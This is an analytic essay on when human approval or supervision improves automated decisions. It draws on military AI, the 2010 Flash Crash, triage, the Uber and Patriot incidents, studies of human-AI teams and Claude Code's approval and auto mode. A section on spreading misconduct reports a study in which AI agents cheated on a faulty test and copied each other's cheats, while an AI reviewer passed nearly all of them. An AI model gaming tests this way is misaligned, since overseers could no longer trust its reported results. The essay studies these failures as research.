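DARPA's objection to central planning applies to computers as much as to people. A central program can also become overloaded, and the whole group fails if an enemy disables that program. This is a good argument for distributing decisions, but people could still make some of them. A commander could approve the actions of the twenty agents near her without delaying the other 99,980.

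DARPA's planned tests will not settle whether people are too slow to intervene. The first phase will compare the self-organising agents with centrally organised software, not with agents under human supervision. In the later phases, teams of agents will compete with each other. DARPA also measures mission length in AI reasoning steps and recovery from failure in messages, but comparing the agents' speed with people's would require measurements in seconds.

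One of DARPA's example applications also fits the argument badly. It covers a whole military campaign, including obtaining raw materials, building factories, running supply lines and fighting. In a real campaign, a decision to build a factory could usually wait an hour for someone to read it.

DARPA has considered a more selective approach in *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers. The agency writes that national security needs AI that acts at a pace beyond "traditional human oversight", and that checking every action beforehand could cause prohibitive delays. It wants researchers to explore ideas such as requiring immediate approval only for high-stakes actions, and monitoring or sampling the rest afterwards. It also wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. In the Moment would have excluded a system that had to ask for guidance on difficult decisions.

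### Deadlines that rivals create

A trader's deadline depends on how fast other traders are, whereas a missile will reach a ship at the same moment however the crew makes decisions. When news raises the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy it at the old price from someone who has not yet updated an offer. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports evidence consistent with this "stale quote sniping" in the market for E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders had been net buyers. It is hard to see what anyone outside the race would lose if every trader became a second slower, but a trader who slowed down alone would lose money.

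Some military deadlines are physical, such as those set by a missile in flight, while others come from competition, as when a general staff plans faster because the enemy does. DARPA's ultimate aim for DICE is superiority in the "OODA loop", which means observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the opponent. If both sides remove people to gain speed, neither may end up ahead, and both will have lost the time in which somebody could have noticed a mistake.

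The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen in such a market. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to match 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders bought and resold the contracts, the volume rose, so the program sold faster. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

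An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The E-mini steadied and had nearly recovered by 3:08 p.m. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

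CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputes the weight many accounts give to the large seller. It points out that the seller made less than 5% of the sales in the worst three and a half minutes, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group has an interest in defending its market, but its figures are compatible with a crash that had no single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. A group of such programs could cause a crash even if none of them malfunctioned.

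The five-second pause shows that interrupting fast systems can help. It is often taken as an argument for human judgement, but a machine imposed it, and five seconds is hardly enough time for anyone to think. The better argument for human supervision is that the sale had already been running for 13 minutes when the pause came. Nobody could have approved each order, but a person had ample time to see the price falling and stop the program.

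An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. US exchanges have since introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly. Regulators also revised the rules for the whole market, so that trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% threshold triggered a halt four times in March 2020. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to read the news, call each other and change their programs' instructions.

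Armed forces could get into a similar spiral if each side's systems treated the other's automatic response as a new attack. There would be no equivalent of a market exchange to stop both sides at once, and a side that paused alone might be hit while it waited. Whitely takes the 1987 missile attack that nearly sank the frigate USS Stark as proof that a ship may need to respond instantly even in peacetime.

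An instant response to an attack need not include a counterattack. In Whitely's fictional battle, the ships shoot down the incoming missiles, and their escorts also fire five missiles at the batteries on the coast. There is no time to discuss shooting down a missile that is six seconds away, and doing so is unlikely to start a war. The strike on the coast is more likely to start one, but it could be delayed for a few minutes. The batteries might fire again during that time, but it would still be possible to defend the ships.

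### Removing approval but keeping supervision

The case for removing human approval is strong for a close-in gun, because the crew may die while someone is deciding. A person can barely supervise single shots, but officers can decide when the gun may fire automatically and, between attacks, review what it did. The Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in about seven months, which left plenty of time for such reviews. In the 2010 sale, too, each order happened too fast for a person to act, but the whole sale lasted long enough for someone to intervene.

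When the connection is broken, a person can neither approve the machine's actions nor supervise them, so a broken connection cannot justify a design that relies on someone watching. The designer has to decide in advance what the machine may do alone, and can limit that permission to the period when the connection is down. Jamming may justify letting a drone finish an attack on a tank that its pilot has selected, but it is a much weaker reason to let the drone look for another target.

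People can be involved most when the limit is their attention, because they have the time and the connection to make some of the decisions. The medic, for example, can review the five hardest cases in under four minutes. If she is conscious and those cases can wait that long, neither speed nor limited attention justifies excluding her from them. But the review is worth her time only if she would notice the software's mistakes.

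## How well do people correct a machine's decisions?

People who approve or supervise a machine's decisions fix some mistakes but also overrule some right decisions. As the machine improves, there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right decisions that people might wrongly overrule. The same medic could therefore improve the results of a poor triage system and worsen those of a good one.

### The break-even rule

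Software that is right with probability p, paired with a medic whose catch rate is c and whose false override rate is f, reaches the right answer with probability T = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c. In operational use, her supervision helps if T is greater than p, so (1 − p)c must be greater than pf. Dividing both sides by f and by 1 − p gives

c/f > p/(1 − p).

If the software is right 98% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 0.98/0.02, or 49. The medic then has to be 49 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right decision. Even if she corrects every mistake, she will make the results worse if she spoils more than about 2% of the right decisions.

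| Software right by itself | c/f must exceed | Limit on f if she catches half the mistakes | c/f must exceed, if a missed mistake costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 0.9 |
| 98% | 49 | 1.0% | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% | 100 |

The basic rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is often false. If leaving one of the software's mistakes in place is K times as bad as spoiling one of its right decisions, the condition becomes c/f > p/(K(1 − p)). For example, the software might wrongly mark a casualty as stable, and he dies, whereas the medic's usual error is to send a soldier to check on someone who really is stable. If the first error is 49 times as bad as the second, she improves on software that is 98% accurate as long as she is more likely to overrule it when it is wrong than when it is right. When a crew refuses to fire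 at a real incoming missile, however, spoiling the right decision may be the worse error, and the required ratio at the same accuracy then rises above 49.

The rule also works only when there is a right answer, so it cannot settle the decisions that DARPA calls difficult. Almost all the evidence on c and f has the same limit. It can help predict whether she would notice that the software has missed internal bleeding, but it cannot establish whether her attitude to risk should take precedence over the one built into the software.

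### What the experiments show

The largest reviews of people working with AI come from one team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a medic does when she has to approve an AI's ranking.

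They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, so that they could compare unlike tasks. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. On tasks where people chose among fixed options, the loss was 0.27. On tasks where they wrote or drew something, people with AI did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, although that gain could be due to chance.

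People and AI working together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help. That is four points below the AI alone, so they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With birds, people scored 81% on their own and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

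The comparison with the better partner is a little harsh, because an employer has to choose between the person and the software before seeing the results. But it is the right comparison for anyone who already knows that the software is more accurate and is deciding whether to keep a person in charge of it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, with almost entirely new studies. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data from 420 of them, and the researchers checked small samples. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so an employer cannot learn from most of this research whether the person adds anything.

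### Radiologists and doctors

Medical studies show in more detail how people respond to wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

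The study reports accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, which amounts to measuring f and c. The last column below applies those rates to suggestions that are right 70% of the time, as they were in the last 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Catch rate (c) | False override rate (f) | c/f | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 64% |
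| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 71% |

The break-even ratio at 70% accuracy is 2.3, so only the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions, by about one percentage point. If they had corrected wrong suggestions and overruled right ones at the same rates, they would have lowered the accuracy of a system that was right 90% of the time to 79%. They would probably have overruled such a system less often, though, so the drop might have been smaller. The researchers also set the error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

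Doctors did not at first gain much from using language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

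More recent trials have found clearer benefits. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study of 101 US doctors working on the kind of case that generalists refer to specialists. They performed better with access to the language model GPT-5.4 than without AI, even though some of those with access did not use it. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors wrote treatment plans, then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their plans' agreement with medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases. Most of the original faults were omissions, such as a test not ordered, and the doctors' revisions seldom made a plan worse. The doctors filtered the advice rather than copying it, though nine are too few to settle the question.

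The comparison with AI alone has changed less. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI in either role than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge now has good reason to give that doctor AI advice, but these trials do not show that a hospital already using a stronger AI would gain by requiring a doctor's approval.

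### Why people miss mistakes

Many governments rely on human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot. They accept wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make its decision worse. Green argues that agencies should have to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt it. Working conditions also matter. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

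*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. The radiologists made errors of commission, as did participants in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Correct AI advice helped the participants greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

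People can also overlook how much their own evidence has in common with the machine's. Suppose that the medic and the software both read a casualty's pulse from the same faulty sensor. She thinks he is stable, the software gives the same assessment, and she becomes more confident although she has learned nothing new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this *correlation neglect*. In its model, this neglect and the overlap between the person's and the AI's information together determine whether the person, the AI or the pair should decide.

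Boredom also makes mistakes harder to catch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch for problems the machine cannot handle. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Better software makes this worse because mistakes are rarer. If each assessment of a casualty has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that all forty are right and the medic sees no mistakes in the whole emergency. Her catch rate may therefore fall as the software improves, although the break-even rule requires c/f to rise.

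Bainbridge's other irony is that an operator who only watches gets little practice at the work, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work did. She also needs to know what has been happening. If the system hands back control late, she has to understand the problem and solve it in the time left.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, an on-the-loop design. Uber was evaluating the car on a public road, so it needed the operator there for safety, whatever it wanted to measure. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving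 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected her | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
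| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. If the software could not avoid a crash within its braking limit, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. The design therefore depended on the operator to notice emergencies by herself.

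The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

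The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. At 44 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed needs about 51 metres to stop. To stop in time, the operator would have had to notice Herzberg when the car was about 2.6 seconds away from her. The operator looked up when the car was less than 20 metres away, and by the time the alarm sounded, no human reaction could have helped.

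The operator's presence gave Uber a reason to leave out protections that it would otherwise have needed, but the crash does not show that the car would have been safer without her. After the crash, Uber restored the manufacturer's emergency braking and told the NTSB that its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US air-defence system that can operate with a human in or on the loop. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless somebody stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

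The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery could have checked a second kind of identification signal, but it had not loaded the codes.

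The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. It fired, and both airmen died. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could not see the wider airspace picture that might have revealed the mistake. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

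Commanders then added a human check by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and reviewed the shootdowns for the service, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this check failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

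The military's account differs from Hawley's. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military found that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the command centre ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", which resembles correlation neglect if the three had a common source of error. Hawley's account suggests a simpler cause, an officer who did not know or had forgotten which mode the system was in. In both accounts, there was a human check that failed to save the pilot.

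The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in that war, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If a system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms over that many flights, almost half the number of real attacks. An operator who trusted every alarm would fire on about four friendly aircraft, even though the software identified nearly every flight correctly.

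The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex one reliably. The two positions are compatible if operators get better training and information as well as more control. More control alone would have done little to save the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down could already have chosen not to fire.

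Stricter approval has its own risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so nobody learned how many the new rule would have let through.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents have made this kind of supervision an everyday task for programmers. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each of these actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers say they noticed what they call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention.

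Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how carefully users check the requests, because even a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", an automatic check that the company was about to make its default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

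Anthropic has an interest in this result, because users who have to approve fewer commands can run its agents for longer. The testers also knew that their own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic gives only catch rates, not the share of safe commands that the testers and the automatic check each blocked, so readers cannot apply the break-even rule to either.

Suppose a user must approve every command, that one in a thousand is dangerous, and that she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the safe ones. If she spends five seconds on each request and loses a minute whenever she rejects a safe command, a thousand requests take her nearly two hours and she prevents an average of 0.136 dangerous commands. For approval to be worth her time, each catch would have to prevent damage equivalent to roughly 14 hours of her work. Deleting a customer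 database could easily do more damage than that, unlike deleting a scratch file. Approval could therefore be worthwhile for a few commands even when people are bad at it, though an automatic check with a higher catch rate would reduce the benefit of human approval.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

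According to a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 usage study on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let an AI agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The rate at which people interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on it, checking fewer actions and stepping in when something looks wrong. Part of the shift may only reflect people eventually changing the default settings, as Anthropic acknowledges in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). More interruptions also do not prove that users catch more mistakes, since they may be interrupting to change their instructions.

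People also pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work and 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a command that follows hundreds of others, and users know better than the software what they wanted.

### When people do add accuracy

People are most useful when they have information the machine lacks. Green discusses Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and call screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. The crew that fired on the Tornado lacked this advantage, because their view of the sky came mostly from the system they were supposed to check.

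A machine can also help by flagging the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose that software is right 98% of the time, and that the 10 cases it flags in every 100 contain three-quarters of its mistakes. It is then right in 85% of the flagged cases, and the break-even ratio for those falls from 49 to 5.7. In the other 90 cases it is right 99.4% of the time, and the ratio rises to 179. A medic with c = 0.6 and f = 0.05, a ratio of 12, would improve the flagged decisions and worsen the rest, so she should review only the flagged ones, even if she has time for all of them.

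The flags must separate right answers from wrong ones. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change how well the person and the AI performed together. Their 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. However, explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A colour on the medic's screen is useful if the software is usually wrong when it shows red, but it may do harm if it looks informative and isn't.

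Extra time helps if it brings new evidence or allows a proper check, but would be less useful if spent looking at the same wrong reading. Even a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing course would have revealed the error. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those without it but took longer.

Splitting the work between a person and a machine may be better than having the person check everything the machine does. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that such comparisons between studies do not establish causes. But the finding makes sense for the medic, who might examine chests while the software tracks forty pulses.

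Training can also help people catch more errors. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, though even the very experienced group missed over half. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the courses are still too short for such a complex job.

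An employer can test how well reviewers catch a machine's errors by inserting known errors, as airport security does when it adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that screeners examine. The inserted errors also keep reviewers alert. With 100 of them, the employer could estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points. Software that is right 98% of the time would take 5,000 cases to make that many errors by itself, and somebody would still have to find them. A hospital that inserted errors into real patients' cases would need to withdraw each one before anyone acted on it.

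## What is lost when no person decides?

A person who slightly lowers a system's accuracy may still be worth keeping in the decision process. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the errors repeatedly affect the same people, whether anyone is accountable for those errors, or who had the right to choose the values behind the ranking. These concerns apply mostly to operational use. A test with simulated casualties harms nobody, though it can miss a fault that later harms real patients.

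### Cases that no test contained

In Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell of the US Marines received an order to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the tanks' turrets turned towards it, and his men urgently asked to fire first. Campbell hesitated and refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. They had been playing in the tanks, which had stood empty since the middle of the night.

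The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, tells this story and asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if targeting software had also identified the tanks as urgent targets. The software's report might have been entirely correct, since there were three tanks and their guns were turning towards American troops. But its designers would hardly have thought to test it on tanks with children inside.

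French also argues that AI systems only match patterns in their training data, so they cannot recognise a real turtle after seeing cartoon ones, as a child can. This is out of date, since current models recognise the turtle easily and could probably handle many situations that their designers never imagined. Some surprises will remain, and a designer might want the software to refer them to a person, but that works only if the software can detect that a case is unusual. An enemy tank aiming its gun looks like a textbook threat even when something about the case is unusual.

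Stories like Campbell's come from people who guessed right. An officer who holds fire against a crewed tank may lose his unit, and ethicists are less likely to tell that story. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have held fire, but it got most of its information from the system it was checking, while Campbell could see the turrets for himself. His story therefore supports keeping a person who can judge the situation independently and has time to act on that judgment.

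### One flaw, forty casualties

Suppose that triage software sends anyone who can still walk to the back of the queue. This usually works, since people close to death seldom walk. But an explosion can damage the lungs or bowels of someone who can still walk afterwards. At the outpost, ten of the forty casualties have such injuries and can still walk, and the software puts all ten behind people with broken arms.

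Suppose also that only one emergency in five involves injuries like these, and that the software makes no mistakes in the other four. It then misplaces ten casualties in every 200, or 5%. The table compares the software with a group of medics who also misplace 5% of casualties, but whose mistakes are unrelated to each other.

| In an emergency with forty casualties | Software with the flawed rule | Medics with unrelated mistakes |
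|---|---|---|
| Average number misplaced | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that nobody is misplaced | 80% | 13% |
| Chance that ten or more are misplaced | 20% | 0.002% |

The software places every casualty correctly in most emergencies, which the medics rarely manage. If every misplaced casualty died, the software and the medics would have equal death tolls in the long run. In practice, somebody may notice that a misplaced casualty is getting worse, and one medic has a better chance of saving two such people than ten at once.

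Unrelated mistakes also make second opinions useful. If two assessors each miss an injury with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both miss it is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two assessors each miss 25% of injuries and their errors are unrelated, about 6% of injuries are missed by both. Two copies of the same software make the same errors, so both miss the same 25% and the second copy adds nothing. Two medics fall somewhere in between. Many triage courses teach medics to begin by sending everyone who can walk to one side, so they may miss the same injuries in people who can walk.

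A manufacturer can correct software everywhere overnight, while retraining thousands of medics may take years. A repeated mistake should also be easier to find in a log than scattered mistakes. But somebody has to look for it, and until then it affects every unit that uses the software. In DARPA's small-unit example, the judgement of one group of experts would become the standard for the whole force, so any bad rule they set would also reach every unit.

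People can miss such a flaw even when they are examining the system. French describes an experiment in which researchers trained software to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. The software then labelled an animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background. The researchers had trained in this flaw on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Too many of their subjects, graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning, trusted the software until they learned how it worked.

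French's stronger point is that the kind of error matters as well as the number. French thinks it would be unethical to use software that made fewer mistakes than medics but consistently underestimated the chances of one race or sex. Such a bias could arise by accident. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, warn that a triage drone trained mainly on images of light-skinned soldiers might struggle to detect injuries on darker skin.

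### Misconduct that spreads between agents

AI agents sometimes break their instructions, and they can learn to do so from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault.

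Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not shown the sentence.

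Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours. After one planted agent cheated, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

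Something similar could happen in triage if a group of agents had to assess each casualty within two minutes. One might record a normal pulse without measuring it, and the others might do the same once they saw that the system had accepted the entry. A test of one agent working alone would probably not reveal this. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work, and testers can arrange this without letting humans help the agents.

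Vaid did not test a human supervisor, so it is unknown whether one would have stopped the cheating. Nobody could easily read the work of 256 agents, and other remedies helped. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

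Claude's behaviour suggests that a person could be useful for repairing faulty tests. Claude reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. Such a report is most useful if it reaches somebody who can repair the test, and one repair would remove every agent's reason to cheat.

### Who answers for a death?

Suppose one of the ten misplaced casualties dies while the soldiers are splinting a broken arm, and his family asks who was responsible. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this fails for machines that learn, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict how the machine will behave. He thought society would either have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

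In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned that it would make its own choices, the commander could not control those choices, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

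People can be responsible for a risk without predicting its exact result. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose cannot know whom it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Likewise, a commander who knows that triage software puts 5% of casualties in the wrong category, and uses it anyway, has made a choice that others can judge. Some philosophers think that too many people are responsible, including designers, testers and buyers, rather than none, though this may not comfort a casualty's family if those people all blame one another.

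Keeping a person in or on the loop can produce the opposite injustice, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame and shields the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although crash investigators had also faulted Uber's safety management.

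The operator had looked away from the road and was partly to blame. But when a company adds a supervisor who cannot realistically catch the machine's mistakes, the supervisor mainly serves to take the blame for them. A medic who must approve forty assignments in ten minutes is in that position. So is DARPA's hospital colonel, unless tuning the software beforehand gave her real control over it, because she would probably be held responsible for decisions she never saw.

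### Can a commander control software she tuned beforehand?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demand *meaningful human control*, by which they mean that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The phrase became popular before anyone had worked out exactly what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough, since a person in the loop may only press a button when a light comes on.

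Their definition adapts a theory of free will, according to which people are responsible for an action if it came from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

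*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on whether the machine's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change than on whether a person is operating the controls. Neither tracking nor tracing, the other condition for meaningful human control, requires a person to approve individual decisions, so a system could work off the loop and meet both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the stricter view of O'Connell and Asaro, who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. They also cite Roorda, who considers proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures sufficient.

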